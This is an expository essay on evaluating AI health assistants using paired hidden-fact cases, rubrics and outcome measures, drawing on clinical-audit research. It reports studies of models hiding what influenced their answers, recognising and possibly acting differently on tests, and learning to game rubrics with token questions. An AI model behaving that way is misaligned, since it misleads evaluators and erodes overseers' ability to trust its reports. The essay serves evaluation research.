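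The 2000 trial should not count as independent support for Luck and colleagues' study of chart accuracy, because the two almost certainly used the same visits. Both describe 160 actor visits to 20 randomly selected doctors at two veterans' clinics, and Peabody is an author of both. A third paper, *Measuring compliance with preventive care guidelines*, reports the same numbers, with ten doctors at each clinic and eight cases for each doctor. Yet the gap between actor-based and chart-based scores was 14 points under Luck and colleagues' scoring and less than 11 under Peabody's.

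In Peabody's trial, the charts understated how well doctors performed, while the records that Schwartz and colleagues examined overstated it. The two results are compatible because the studies measured different things. Peabody's team counted actions that a guideline required, which doctors often perform without recording. Schwartz and colleagues assessed whether the plan suited the patient, and a doctor can fully record a plan that addresses the wrong problem.

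### The same fault in AI systems

AI systems also apply correct rules to the wrong situation. In *A Real-World Evaluation of LLM Medication Safety Reviews in NHS Primary Care*, Normand, Borsi and colleagues (2025) had a clinician check an AI system's medication reviews, based on real records, for 277 patients. The system flagged every patient who had a problem, but it got all the issues and the intervention right for only 46.9 per cent of patients. Failures to reason about context outnumbered factual errors by about six to one. The clinician saw the same coded record as the system, so the study could not detect facts that nobody had recorded.

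People often leave out such facts when they write to a chatbot. *What's Up, Doc?* (2025), an analysis of real health conversations, describes a user who asked how to lower a laboratory value and only later mentioned that a clinician thought the cause was genetic and nothing could be done about it. Systems also proceed on facts they haven't established. In *Medical Knowledge Is Not All You Need* (2026), a study of wound care at home, models confirmed what objects were without being able to see them ("Yes, that is tape") and told patients to carry on.

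*MedConceal* (Han, Chan and colleagues, 2026) tested whether systems ask about concerns that patients don't volunteer. Its 300 cases were built from health discussions on Reddit, and the simulated patients revealed concerns such as fear or cost only when asked suitable questions. In conversations of about eight turns, 159 human clinicians drew out 56 per cent of the concerns, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 drew out 52 per cent and GPT-5.2 drew out 25 per cent. GPT-5.2 often named the right concern afterwards even though the patient had not mentioned it. In a second task, the clinician or model had to address the main concern and guide the patient towards a plan. The humans succeeded in 43 per cent of cases, Sonnet in 29 per cent and GPT-5.2 in 8 per cent. These models are about a year old, and newer ones may ask more.

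Longer conversations helped some models. With 20 turns, a medical model called Doctor-R1 matched the humans' 43 per cent, but it succeeded on different cases. In the 65 cases that only the humans solved, it used 89 per cent of its turns to reassure or instruct the patient and under 1 per cent to ask about concerns. One patient with an injured knee lived on a remote island. The human clinician learned that travel was costly and difficult and suggested a video consultation, while Doctor-R1 recommended an orthopaedic examination from the start and never learned about the travel problem. An automated evaluator rated Doctor-R1 as clearly empathetic in 76 per cent of its turns, against 23 per cent for the humans, so it would have scored higher than them on a rubric that rewarded warmth.

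Agents outside medicine behave similarly. *AM-Bench* (2026) removed or blurred parts of agents' instructions. When the missing part was a constraint on how to do the task, agents completed the task only 2.1 percentage points less often, but followed the constraint 73 points less often. Some of these failures aren't the agent's fault. Nobody can ask about every conceivable constraint, so a fair test hides a fact that a sensible person would have thought to ask about.

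### Building a pair

To adapt the actor method to an AI system, the evaluator starts with a fact that changes the right decision. It should be a fact that a person might leave out but that one reasonable question would reveal. For instance, someone asking for help cancelling a phone contract might not mention that it ends in three days, so cancelling now would incur a needless fee. The fact can also be something the person wants. In *On paper it was a surgical success*, an interview study with specialists, a surgeon recalls finding three inflammations during an operation and treating them all, which made the patient furious. Before anyone runs the test, people who know the field should determine the right decision with and without the fact.

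Requests that look purely administrative make good cases. *PatientAgentBench* gives the example of two agents that receive the same request for an appointment and both make correct tool calls. One books the appointment immediately, while the other first asks about the symptoms, discovers a risky drug interaction and arranges an urgent consultation. Across ten models, the pass rate for judging urgency ranged from 32 to 88 per cent.

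Next, the evaluator writes down which questions will lead the simulated user to reveal the fact. Similarly, the coders who listened to Weiner's recordings wrote an example question for each red flag before listening for the doctor to ask something like it. The evaluator must also decide in advance whether an open question such as "Is there anything else?" counts, or the simulated user will treat it differently from run to run. Han and colleagues also blocked questions that only listed the benchmark's categories of concern, since a model could otherwise score well by reciting them.

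The two versions should match in everything except the planted fact and what follows from it. In *MedEinst*, Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2026) made 5,383 pairs of written diagnostic cases by replacing only the evidence that distinguishes one disease from another. Four physicians checked 1,500 of the pairs for qualities including plausibility and minimal editing, and 96.1 per cent passed. Such a review is necessary because a careless edit can leave a patient with symptoms that contradict each other.

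Language models can give different answers to the same prompt, so a single run of each version is weak evidence that changing the case affected the decision. *Do Language Models Share Your Doctor's Priorities?* (2026) ran every version ten times and used repeats of the unchanged case as a baseline. Rewording the case changed the decision no more often than repeating it did, while reversing what the patient wanted changed the decision far more often, as it should.

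Two controls help detect a system that reacts to any new detail, relevant or not. The first adds a fact that should make no difference. *Counterfactual Auditing of Bias in Open-Source Large Language Models for Clinical Triage* (2026) adds one phrase to a case, such as a need for an interpreter, and checks whether the urgency rating stays the same. The second uses the case without the complication to check whether the system asks needless questions. *LHAW* (2026), a test of agents given incomplete instructions, found that GPT-5.2 asked for more clarification than it needed in 38 per cent of the trials in which it asked anything.

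### Scoring a pair

Let $p_1$ be the share of runs in which the system makes the special decision (say, advising the person to wait three days) when the planted fact is present, and $p_0$ the share when it is absent. The effect of the fact on the decision is

$$D = p_1 - p_0$$

A system that never asks about the hidden fact receives the same conversation in both versions, so its $D$ is zero apart from chance, however good its replies look. A system that tells everyone to wait also scores zero. Only a system that finds out the fact and acts on it scores close to 1.

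Another common measure is the share of pairs in which the system gets both versions right. *Evaluating Counterfactual Sensitivity to Patient Information in Medication-Safety Reasoning* (Hou, Liu and colleagues, 2026) applied it to 28 models. Its cases state every fact openly, so they test whether a model uses a fact, not whether it asks for it. Average accuracy was 63.6 per cent on ordinary cases and 45.1 per cent on cases in which a changed fact, such as age or kidney function, altered whether a safety rule applied. The models got both versions right in 20.0 per cent of pairs. The best score was 48.3 per cent, by Gemini 3.1 Pro.

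A model that answered 45 per cent of questions correctly, with errors falling at random, would get both right about 20 per cent of the time (0.45 × 0.45), so the 20 per cent figure doesn't prove that models ignore the changed fact. The direction of the errors is better evidence. Averaged over the 28 models, accuracy was about 58 per cent when the patient's details made a warning apply and 37 per cent when they meant that it no longer applied. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 75 and 78 per cent, so this weakness isn't inevitable.

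Chen and colleagues use a measure that separates persistence from general inaccuracy. They take only the pairs in which the model diagnosed the original case correctly, and count how often it gives the *same* diagnosis to the altered case:

$$R_{\text{bias}} = \frac{\text{pairs with the original right and its diagnosis repeated for the altered case}}{\text{pairs with the original right}}$$

A model that gives some third, unrelated diagnosis has failed the altered case, but it does not raise this rate.

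### The asthma case in four versions

The assistant in the earlier asthma example recommended stepping up treatment and never learned that the person couldn't afford their inhaler. Medical Xpress (2010) reports Weiner's advice to understand why a patient isn't controlling their asthma before increasing the dose. The following test is invented, and a clinician would need to confirm the plans.

All four versions open with the same message. The person describes two months of worsening asthma and asks whether they need something stronger. They also give two hints, that it has been a hard year since the warehouse closed and that the cough is worst after lying down. The simulated user reveals more only if the assistant asks about heartburn or about the inhaler's use or cost.

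| Version | Answer about the inhaler | Answer about heartburn | Plan to look for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither problem | "Every day, as prescribed" | "Hardly ever" | See the prescriber about stepping up treatment |
| Cost | "Only on bad days, I can't afford it" | "Hardly ever" | Ask for a cheaper inhaler and use it daily before any step up |
| Reflux | "Every day, as prescribed" | "Most nights" | Ask the prescriber to consider reflux before adding asthma medicine |
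| Both | "Only on bad days, I can't afford it" | "Most nights" | Cheaper inhaler, and ask about reflux |

The signs that call for emergency care should be the same in every version. If the assistant leaves them out when the person is short of money, that is a separate fault.

Suppose the evaluator runs the first two versions 20 times each. In the cost version, the assistant asks about the inhaler in 12 runs and recommends a cheaper one in 9 of those. In the version with neither problem, it recommends a cheaper inhaler once. Then $p_1$ is 0.45, $p_0$ is 0.05 and $D$ is 0.40. Of the 11 failures in the cost version, the assistant didn't ask in 8 and didn't use the answer in 3. With so few runs, the uncertainty in $D$ is wide (roughly 0.16 to 0.64), and more runs would narrow it only for this case. To learn how the assistant handles money problems in general, the evaluator needs cases with other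 illnesses and other hints.

In another version, the user states the fact in the first message: "I lost my job and only use it on bad days." If the assistant now gives the right plan every time, it can handle the cost problem but needs to ask more questions. If it still recommends a stronger medicine, teaching it to ask questions won't help much.

### Whether the written reasoning names what changed the answer

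Evaluators can also use pairs of prompts to test a model's explanations. When two prompts differ in one respect and the answers differ consistently, the evaluator knows what caused the change and can check whether the model's written reasoning mentions it. Researchers call reasoning that mentions the cause "faithful". They usually test for faithfulness with exam questions, adding a hint that points to a wrong answer.

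In *Lie to Me*, Young (2026) gave 498 multiple-choice questions to 12 open-weight reasoning models, first without a hint and then with each of six hints, for 41,832 runs in all. The hints attributed the wrong answer to various sources, including a Stanford professor, the model itself in a supposed earlier conversation, and an answer key supposedly obtained without authorisation. With the five hints that were added text, models switched to the wrong answer in 10,276 runs. A judge model, Claude Sonnet 4, found that the reasoning acknowledged the hint in 69.7 per cent of those runs. The rate ranged from 39.7 per cent for Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9 per cent for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. Models acknowledged the unauthorised answer key most often (79.4 per cent) and their own supposed earlier answer least often (35.5 per cent).

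These rates depend heavily on the method. Young extended a 2025 study, led by a different Chen, that found rates of 25 per cent for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 39 per cent for DeepSeek-R1. Young's figure for DeepSeek-R1 was 74.8 per cent, and he suggests that his more explicit hints, a broader definition of acknowledgement and changes to the model may account for the difference. The rates also vary with the grader. A second grading method, which looked for key phrases first and used judge models only for unclear cases, put the overall rate at 82.6 per cent. For the professor hint, it gave 97.3 per cent, while Claude Sonnet 4, as the judge, gave 53.9 per cent. The phrase search accepted any mention of the professor, but the judge had to decide whether the reasoning relied on the professor's view.

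The final answers that users see are even less informative than the reasoning. By a rough keyword count, Young found that models mentioned the hint in about 87.5 per cent of their reasoning texts and 28.6 per cent of their final answers. GPT-OSS-120B mentioned it in 93 per cent of its reasoning texts and none of its answers. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) reports that in 55.4 per cent of 10,506 influenced cases the model named the hint only in its reasoning, and in 11.8 per cent it named the hint in neither place. The paper's totals are so close to Young's that the two may well share data, so it adds detail more than confirmation. An evaluator whose transcripts contain only the final answers will miss most of these acknowledgements.

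Reasoning can also stay much the same while the answer changes. *Do Models Know Why They Changed Their Mind?* (2026) examined 71 pairs of responses in which a model gave opposite answers to the same question under different conditions. The reasoning texts in these pairs were 96 per cent as similar to each other as those in pairs with matching answers. GPT-4o was the only model whose reasoning reliably changed along with its answer. However, a measure of overall similarity can miss small but important changes. In the asthma case, one new sentence about money would justify a different plan and leave most of the text unchanged.

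The opposite fault, where the explanation mentions a fact that the answer doesn't reflect, matters more for anyone who grades by reading. Hou and colleagues found that models' explanations often acknowledged the changed fact about the patient while the final answer kept the old warning. A grader using a rubric item such as "takes account of the patient's kidney function" would probably give credit for the mention. An answer can also be wrong when the model is honest about what influenced it. *CRoS* (2026) describes a training method that makes models more likely to name a hint, and in its examples the model names the hint and still gives the wrong answer.

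It is safer to treat the assistant's stated reason as a prediction to test. If the assistant writes that it recommends a generic inhaler because the person lost their job, the evaluator can rerun the case with the person still employed and see whether the recommendation changes.

### Simulated users and suspected tests

Most evaluators will have a language model play the user, and these simulated users differ from people. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026) compared 31 simulated users with 451 real ones on customer-service tasks and found that the simulated users created an "easy mode" that inflated agents' success. *Lost in Simulation* (Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues, 2026) found that simulated users made agents look better than they were on moderately difficult tasks and worse on hard ones, and that changing the model that played the user moved success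 rates by up to 9 points. The simulation was least accurate for speakers of African American Vernacular English and Indian English.

The main danger in a test with a hidden fact is that the simulated user will reveal it too easily. The evaluator should read a sample of conversations to see what prompted each disclosure, and discard runs in which the simulated user volunteered the fact. Having a few people play the same role shows whether the simulated user reveals the fact more readily than they do. Using the same simulated user for both versions also helps, because some of its peculiarities will affect both and cancel out in $D$.

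The system may also identify a case as a likely test, as doctors sometimes do. In *Impact of Unannounced Standardized Patient Audit and Feedback on Care* (Schwartz, Peskin and colleagues, 2020), the researchers emailed clinicians after each of 217 visits by actors to ask whether they had thought the patient was real. The clinicians had suspected an actor in 19 visits and thought the patient was real in 73, and they did not reply about the rest. They did not perform detectably differently when they suspected an actor, but with so few suspected visits the study could have missed a modest difference.

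Knowing for certain that a patient is an actor may matter more than suspecting it. *Comparing Announced with Unannounced Standardized Patients for Assessing Diagnostic Error* (Schwartz, Weiner and Binns-Calvey, 2011) compared the 111 internists with 59 final-year medical students who saw the same actors in an announced test. The internists' odds of planning appropriate care were 0.43 times the students'. If experienced doctors are at least as competent as students, the announcement probably explains much of the difference, though the two groups also worked in very different settings.

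Language models are fairly good at recognising tests. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) showed 12 models a mix of test transcripts and real conversations and asked which were which. The models' AUROC ranged from 0.76 to 0.89, and the newest model in each closed-source family did best. Because the researchers asked directly, they regard these scores as an upper limit on how well a model would recognise tests unprompted, provided that it answers honestly when asked.

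Recognising a test does not always change a model's behaviour. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites Knecht and others, who found that reasoning models behaved much the same whether or not they said they were in a test. It also cites an experiment in which researchers trained a model to act differently when it recognised a test, which shows that such a change is possible.

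Evaluators can make a test harder to recognise by writing cases that resemble real requests. The questions that Li and colleagues put to their models work well as a checklist, including whether the phrasing seems spontaneous, whether the requester appears to know already what a good answer looks like, and whether a subtly wrong answer would hurt anyone. If a system still suspects a test, it will probably take more care than usual over something as easy as asking about an inhaler, so failing to ask is stronger evidence about its ordinary behaviour than asking.

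## Write criteria that test suitability as well as compliance

Paired cases show whether a hidden fact changes a system's decision, but they cover only the situations someone thought to invent. For other conversations, evaluators rely on written criteria. These can fail, as they did in the first asthma rubric, where every criterion described something the reply should contain and the reply contained all of it. US hospitals have worked under such criteria for more than twenty years, and their experience shows which ones are useful.

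### How a required element becomes a box to tick

In 2002 the Joint Commission, which accredits US hospitals, began requiring them to report standard data on their care. Some of the measures seem to have helped. The share of eligible heart-attack patients who left hospital with a beta-blocker, a drug that eases the load on the heart, rose from 87.3 per cent in 2002 to 98.3 per cent in 2009. Chassin, Loeb and colleagues (2010) report these gains in *Accountability Measures*, but concede that nobody can say how much of the improvement would have happened anyway, because nearly every hospital took part and there was no comparison group.

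They proposed that regulators hold hospitals only to measures that pass four tests. More than one good study must show that the care improves outcomes. The measure must capture whether the care really took place. Few other steps should separate the care from the outcome, and the measure should do little or no harm. Of the 28 measures they examined, 22 passed.

Four of the six failed measures did not capture whether the care was delivered. Three covered advice to stop smoking, and the other covered discharge instructions for patients with heart failure. For these heart failure patients, thorough teaching at discharge and coordinated follow-up reduce emergency visits and readmissions. But a hospital met the measure if a clinician ticked a box or otherwise documented the activity, so a printed sheet could earn the same credit as a long conversation. Chassin and colleagues cite research that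 found no relationship between hospitals' scores on the discharge measure and their readmission rates. They contrast the discharge measure with the one for aspirin after a heart attack, which reviewers check against the record of medicines given to the patient.

An AI transcript has an advantage here because it contains the advice itself, which a grader can read. But when a criterion is loosely worded, grading goes back to checking only compliance. The AI examples in this table are invented.

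| Test | Hospital measures that failed it | A rubric criterion with a similar fault |
|---|---|---|
| Strong evidence that the action helps | None of the 28 | "Includes a disclaimer", if nobody has shown that disclaimers help |
| Captures whether the care took place | Smoking advice, discharge instructions | "Mentions inhaler technique", which half a sentence satisfies |
| Few steps before the outcome | Assessing the heart's pumping function in heart failure | "Suggests a blood test", with no point for explaining what to do about the result |
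| Little risk of harm | First antibiotic within six hours for pneumonia | "Advises emergency care" in every case, including mild ones |

The antibiotic measure started from a sensible idea, since some evidence suggested that early treatment helped patients with pneumonia. But under the time limit, hospitals gave antibiotics to patients who turned out not to have pneumonia. A criterion that suits the patients its writers had in mind can be wrong for others who look similar when they arrive.

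### A checklist with near-perfect compliance

Surgery provides a much larger test of how useful a compliance figure is. The World Health Organization's surgical safety checklist has 19 items, which the team goes through at three pauses: before the anaesthetic, before the first cut and before the patient leaves the theatre. For example, the team confirms the patient's identity and the planned operation, and everyone gives their name and role.

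*A surgical safety checklist to reduce morbidity and mortality* (2009) compared 3,733 patients before the checklist with 3,955 after it, in eight hospitals around the world. The death rate fell from 1.5 to 0.8 per cent and the complication rate from 11.0 to 7.0 per cent. From July 2010, Ontario's health ministry required hospitals to report publicly how often they used a checklist. They reported using it in 92 per cent of operations in the spring of that year and at least 98 per cent afterwards.

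*Introduction of Surgical Safety Checklists in Ontario, Canada* (Urbach, Govindarajan and colleagues, 2014) compared three-month periods before and after 101 hospitals adopted the checklist, with more than 100,000 procedures in each period. Adjusted for differences between patients, the share who died in hospital or within 30 days of surgery fell from 0.71 to 0.65 per cent, a change small enough to be due to chance. The share with complications fell only from 3.86 to 3.82 per cent.

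Atul Gawande, whose research team had helped develop the checklist, blamed the way Ontario introduced it. In *When checklists work and when they don't*, he argues that if the checklist was mandated without team training, a measurement three months later would include many teams that weren't really using it. He points to the United Kingdom, where nearly all hospitals reported adopting the checklist, but observers saw teams follow its critical elements in 9 per cent of cases. In PSNet's *In Conversation With… Lucian Leape, MD* (2015), Leape, a surgeon and patient-safety researcher, says he thinks the checklist works by making everyone in the room feel responsible for the patient, which ticking off the items does not achieve.

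Urbach's team replied in *Adoption of Surgical Safety Checklists in Ontario, Canada* (2014) that few critics had considered the other explanation, that the checklist did less than the early studies reported. Most of those studies compared results at the same hospitals before and after they adopted the checklist. Studies could also overstate its benefit if they counted only operations where the team completed it, because teams tend to skip it in emergencies, when patients are more likely to die.

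The numbers partly support both sides. The Ontario data are compatible with anything from a 20 per cent fall in the odds of death to a 3 per cent rise. That range excludes the halving seen in the first study but includes the 18 per cent reduction that Gawande cites from US veterans' hospitals, where teams had a day of training. The province required no formal team training. Even so, 97 of the 101 hospitals said they had used an educational programme or some other special effort to introduce the checklist, but nobody measured what the teams then did.

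Better evidence that the checklist can work came from a trial that randomised the order in which five surgical specialties at two Norwegian hospitals adopted it. Haugen, Søfteland and colleagues, in *Effect of the World Health Organization Checklist on Patient Outcomes*, found that complications fell from 19.9 per cent before the checklist to 11.5 per cent in operations where teams completed all three parts. The drop was 7.5 points rather than 8.4 across all operations after the checklist was introduced, including those where teams did not complete it, so selective use explains little of the drop. The overall fall in deaths, from 1.6 to 1.0 per cent, could have been due to chance. The groups also differed in ways that adjustment may not have fully corrected. For example, orthopaedic operations made up 33 per cent of those before the checklist and 55 per cent of those with it.

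A checklist can be recorded as complete when much of it was not said aloud. *Does the Surgical Safety Checklist need a co-pilot?* (Møller, Sørensen and colleagues, 2025) compared video of 45 operations in one Danish theatre with the electronic records. The records showed 89 per cent of the items as completed, but the researchers saw and heard only 47 per cent. (They counted an item only if somebody said it aloud at the right time, so a silent check counted as missing.) The first two pauses took place in every operation, so every team would have got full marks for them on a criterion such as "held the pause", even though teams covered only 40 per cent of the items in the first and 47 per cent in the second.

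So the Ontario result has two possible explanations, and the compliance figures can't show which is right, because hospitals would have reported much the same numbers either way. The same problem arises when an AI system scores 98 per cent on a rubric but its users fare no better. The criteria may describe actions that don't help, or graders may be giving credit for actions that barely took place.

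### Rating whether an action suits a type of patient

Writing a criterion for suitability requires deciding what suits whom. In the 1980s, the research institute RAND and the University of California, Los Angeles developed a formal way to do this in medicine, the RAND/UCLA appropriateness method. Brook, Chassin and colleagues (1991) explain in *A Method for the Detailed Assessment of the Appropriateness of Medical Technologies* that clinical trials often take place under ideal conditions, so applying their results to ordinary patients takes judgement. The method organises that judgement in five steps.

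1. A core group reviews the research and writes a list of patient scenarios. According to *ESSKA consensus initiative*, which describes the method's use in orthopaedics, the list takes the form of a matrix that combines features such as symptoms, medical history, test results and what the patient expects.
2. Each panellist receives the evidence and rates the treatment for every scenario alone, from 1 to 9. On the scale in *A multidisciplinary Delphi consensus to define evidence-based quality indicators*, 1 means highly inappropriate and 9 highly appropriate, while 5 means that benefits and harms are about equal or that the rater cannot judge.
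3. The panel meets and discusses the ratings. Nobody has to agree with anybody else.
4. Each panellist rates every scenario again.
5. The organisers take the median for each scenario. *Modulate Obesity and relateD metabolic complIcations For Yielding improvements in IBD outcomes*, a protocol for bowel disease, uses the standard bands: 1 to 3 is inappropriate, 4 to 6 uncertain and 7 to 9 appropriate. A split panel makes the result uncertain whatever the median. With eight to ten panellists, three or more ratings in the bottom band and three or more in the top band count as a split.

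Suppose nine clinicians rate the advice "ask your prescriber about stronger treatment" for a person whose asthma is getting worse. The ratings below are invented.

| What the assistant knows about the inhaler | Second-round ratings | Median | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Used daily, with good technique | 6, 7, 7, 7, 8, 8, 8, 9, 9 | 8 | Appropriate |
| Used only on bad days, because of the price | 1, 1, 2, 2, 2, 3, 3, 4, 5 | 2 | Inappropriate |
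| Nothing yet | 2, 2, 3, 5, 7, 7, 7, 8, 8 | 7 | Uncertain (split panel) |

The last row describes the assistant's situation in the asthma conversation. Medical panels normally rate scenarios in which the relevant facts are known, so anyone adapting the method to conversations needs to add rows for cases where facts are missing and have the panel rate questions as well as treatments. If the clinicians give "ask how the person uses the inhaler before suggesting a change" a high median rating for that row, without a split, the evaluator can defend making it a criterion.

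*Surgical Antimicrobial Prophylaxis in Neonates and Children with Special High-Risk Conditions* gives the usual definition of an appropriate procedure, which is one whose expected benefits exceed its expected harms by a wide margin, regardless of cost. The central fact in the asthma case is the person's lack of money, which affects the expected benefit because an inhaler they cannot buy will not help them. Although the definition disregards cost, this fact therefore belongs in the description of the patient, where the panel can take it into account.

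A matrix can hold only a limited number of features. If a panel didn't think of money, the matrix would have no row for it, and the contextual errors described earlier would pass as appropriate care. Panels are also slow and expensive, so they make sense for recurring situations, such as a request for stronger medicine, while individual reviewers handle unusual conversations. The diabetic foot panel used the method to rate 42 candidate quality measures, and an evaluator could ask a panel to rate draft rubric criteria in the same way. RAND's guide to the method is Fitch (2001), *The Rand/UCLA appropriateness method user's manual*.

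### Points, and who writes the criteria

Rubrics for AI conversations usually give each criterion a number of points, and some subtract points for harmful content. If criterion $k$ is worth $p_k$ points, and $v_k$ is 1 when the reply meets it and 0 when it doesn't, the score is the points earned divided by the most that a reply could earn:

$$S = \frac{\sum_k p_k v_k}{\sum_{k:\,p_k>0} p_k}$$

Only positive points count in the denominator, so a reply that does everything right and nothing harmful scores 100 per cent. If the rubric has no negative points, the score is the weighted share described earlier.

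HealthBench, which OpenAI published in 2025, is the best-known rubric of this kind in health. It has 5,000 conversations, with grading criteria written by physicians. *PatientAgentBench* reports that only 14 per cent of the criteria are reusable, because the physicians wrote each of the others for a single conversation. It treats this as a weakness, since every new scenario needs new criteria. This is also a strength, because a physician who has read the conversation can write "asks whether the person can afford the inhaler", which would make no sense in a general list.

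Newer benchmarks have taken both routes. HealthBench Professional (2026) has physicians adjudicate the rubrics and selects difficult cases. PatientAgentBench applies the same 102 criteria to every conversation, in six groups that include clinical safety, triage (judging how urgent a problem is) and workflow accuracy. Scoring the groups separately is useful because a single total could have hidden much of the difference between the benchmark's two booking agents, described earlier, which earn the same score for workflow and differ only in their scores for triage and safety.

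PatientAgentBench's judges scored within one point of the clinicians on a five-point scale in 79 to 93 per cent of comparisons, which matched or exceeded the clinicians' agreement with each other. Agreement within one point is a lenient standard, because two graders picking scores at random would meet it 52 per cent of the time, and more often if both favoured the middle of the scale.

Reusable criteria can test suitability if they describe a kind of question to ask instead of a particular fact. "Finds out how the person is using their present treatment before suggesting a change" works for asthma, blood pressure and back pain. The same approach would work outside medicine, for example with a customer who wants a faster broadband package when their connection is slow because the router is in a cupboard.

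### Checking obligations phase by phase

Compliance criteria are still important for duties that are the same for everyone, such as confirming a caller's identity before discussing their insurance. A system that neglects one of these duties has failed even if its answers are good. *All Required, In Order* (Kulkarni, Lyzhov and colleagues, 2026) describes a method for checking such duties over a whole conversation.

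They divide the conversation into phases, each with one obligation. For every phase, the evaluator records the turn where it starts, the turn where it is first properly completed, a verdict, and the passage that supports the verdict. The conversation passes if it meets two conditions. Coverage means that every required phase has a positive verdict. OrderSafe means that no phase begins too early, in those cases where starting early could cause harm. If phase $i$ must finish before phase $j$ starts, with $e_i$ the finishing turn and $s_j$ the starting turn, the rule is

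$$e_i < s_j$$

The evaluator always uses the earliest start, so an agent cannot make up for disclosing information too early by checking the caller's identity afterwards. Requirements can also depend on what has happened so far. In an insurance call, for instance, if the insurer restricts one of the drugs, the agent does not have to ask about the patient's share of the price.

Much of the method's appeal is practical. Simple text patterns and rules settle the clear cases, and using a language model only for the ambiguous ones limits the cost. The rules always give the same result on the same findings, and a compliance team can rerun last week's calls when a regulation changes. A reviewer who doubts a verdict can go straight to the passage behind it. Kulkarni and colleagues say that agreement on the phase labels reached a kappa of about 0.9 after calibration on two or three calls, where 1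 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce. But they demonstrate the method on only two conversations and do not report how often it errs at scale. They work at Interactly.ai and AIMon Labs, and one of the conversations came from their own deployment.

That conversation also shows how strict the rule is. An AI agent phoned an insurer to check a patient's cover for two drugs. It completed every required phase, but the call failed because the agent asked about cover at turn 42, before it finished identifying the patient at turn 52. In the published extract, the insurer's representative did not confirm the cover until turns 80 and 81. On that evidence, the call failed for an early question, not an early disclosure. The two are not equally serious, though an organisation may well want to forbid both.

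Their other example, an interview about a patient's breathing problems, shows what a compliance list can leave out. The interviewer must cover the main complaint, danger signs, medical history, smoking and exposure to things like dust, but current medicines and how well they are working are optional. An interview with our asthma patient could pass on both coverage and order even if nobody mentioned the inhaler. This is a fault in the list rather than the method, because a clinician could make the medicines phase compulsory. However, the clinician would first have to recognise that it mattered.

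### Five criteria for the asthma conversation

This example uses an invented rubric and two possible replies to the person whose asthma is getting worse. The first resembles the original. It sends them to their prescriber, lists the warning signs, explains how to use the inhaler and is easy to read. The second is also easy to read and lists the warning signs, but then asks how often they use the inhaler and whether anything, such as side effects or the price, makes it harder to use.

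| Criterion | Points | First reply | Second reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refers the person to a clinician | 5 | 5 | 0 |
| Gives warning signs | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Explains inhaler technique | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| Uses plain language | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Asks why the present inhaler is not working or not being used | 5 | 0 | 5 |
| Total | 20 | 15 (75%) | 12 (60%) |

The second reply serves this person better because only it is likely to reveal that they cannot afford the inhaler. Each criterion in the table is reasonable by itself, but the second reply scores lower because the question counts only as much as the referral, and the first reply also earns points for technique.

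One remedy is to give the question more points. If it is worth $w$ points, the first reply scores $15/(15+w)$ and the second $(7+w)/(15+w)$, so the second wins only when $w$ is greater than 8. At 9 points, the scores are 62.5 and 66.7 per cent. This ranks the replies correctly, but the first still gets a respectable mark for advice that may lead to a more expensive inhaler. The threshold also depends on the rest of the list. Adding another three-point item that only the first reply meets would raise it to 11.

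A mandatory criterion avoids this. The evaluator declares that a reply which fails it scores zero, whatever else it does:

$$S_{\text{mandatory}} = m \times S$$

Here $m$ is 1 if the reply meets every mandatory criterion and 0 otherwise. If the question is mandatory, the first reply drops from 75 per cent to 0, while the second stays at 60. Adding easy items to the list can no longer reverse the ranking.

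Making a criterion mandatory makes grading errors more serious. Suppose the judge overlooks the question in 5 per cent of the replies that ask it. Each of those replies, if otherwise perfect, would lose a quarter of its score under points alone, but all of it if the criterion is mandatory. If a rubric has four mandatory criteria, and the judge wrongly fails each of them 5 per cent of the time, independently, about 19 per cent of faultless replies will score zero. The opposite error is just as serious. A judge that mistakes "remember to use it every day" for a question would raise the first reply's score from 0 to 100 per cent. Mandatory criteria should therefore be few, and a person should check a sample of the judge's verdicts on them, both passes and failures.

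The criterion will also be wrong for some people. Someone too breathless to finish a sentence needs an ambulance, and asking about the price of inhalers would waste time. Another person may already have explained that they use the inhaler every day and that a nurse watched them do it last week. So the criterion should require the question unless the person has already answered it or describes an emergency, a condition similar to the branching requirements in Kulkarni and colleagues' method. The judge then also has to decide correctly whether each exception applies.

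The wording matters too, because an assistant can ask a compulsory question just to meet the criterion. It could recommend a stronger medicine and add "Are you using your inhaler?" as its last line, and a model trained on the score might learn to end every reply that way. Using the order rule, the evaluator can require the assistant to establish how the person uses the inhaler before it recommends stronger treatment, so that the late question fails. A further criterion should check that the plan deals with the answer, since many of the doctors in Weiner's study seem to have heard about a problem and then planned as if they hadn't.

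That further criterion can be applied only once the user has answered, so it matters how much of the conversation is scored. HealthBench's conversations are fixed, with no simulated patient to respond, so an assistant that asks first can't earn its remaining points in a later turn. With a simulated or real user, the second assistant would hear "I can't afford it" and could tell the person to ask their prescriber for a cheaper inhaler. That would earn the five points for referral and bring its total to 17 out of 20, or 85 per cent. It would miss only the points for explaining how to use an inhaler that the person is about to replace.

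A score of zero also hides the difference between a polite, incomplete answer and a dangerous one. A developer whose system fails the mandatory question in most conversations will see little sign of progress on the other criteria. It is better to report both the share of conversations that fail a mandatory criterion and the ordinary points score for all conversations. For the two replies above, the evaluator would write "75 per cent, failed to ask" and "60 per cent, passed".

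## Measure what happened to the person afterwards

A rubric judges only the text of a conversation, even when it includes the right mandatory question. An assistant can ask about the inhaler, hear about the lost job and recommend a cheaper one, and the person may still never buy it. To find out whether higher scores go with better outcomes for people, an evaluator needs to measure both for the same system. Researchers in Kenya have collected both measures, on thousands of patients, for a tool called AI Consult.

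AI Consult is a tool belonging to Penda Health, a network of primary care clinics in and around Nairobi. Most of the staff who see patients there are clinical officers, who hold a three-year diploma in clinical medicine. As an officer fills in the electronic record, the tool sends the entries to OpenAI's GPT-4o and shows a green, yellow or red signal with advice. Red marks a possible safety problem. The officer makes every decision, and the patient never sees the tool. Its evaluators could score the text or follow up the patients, the same choice that evaluators of a chatbot have.

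### Fewer errors in the notes

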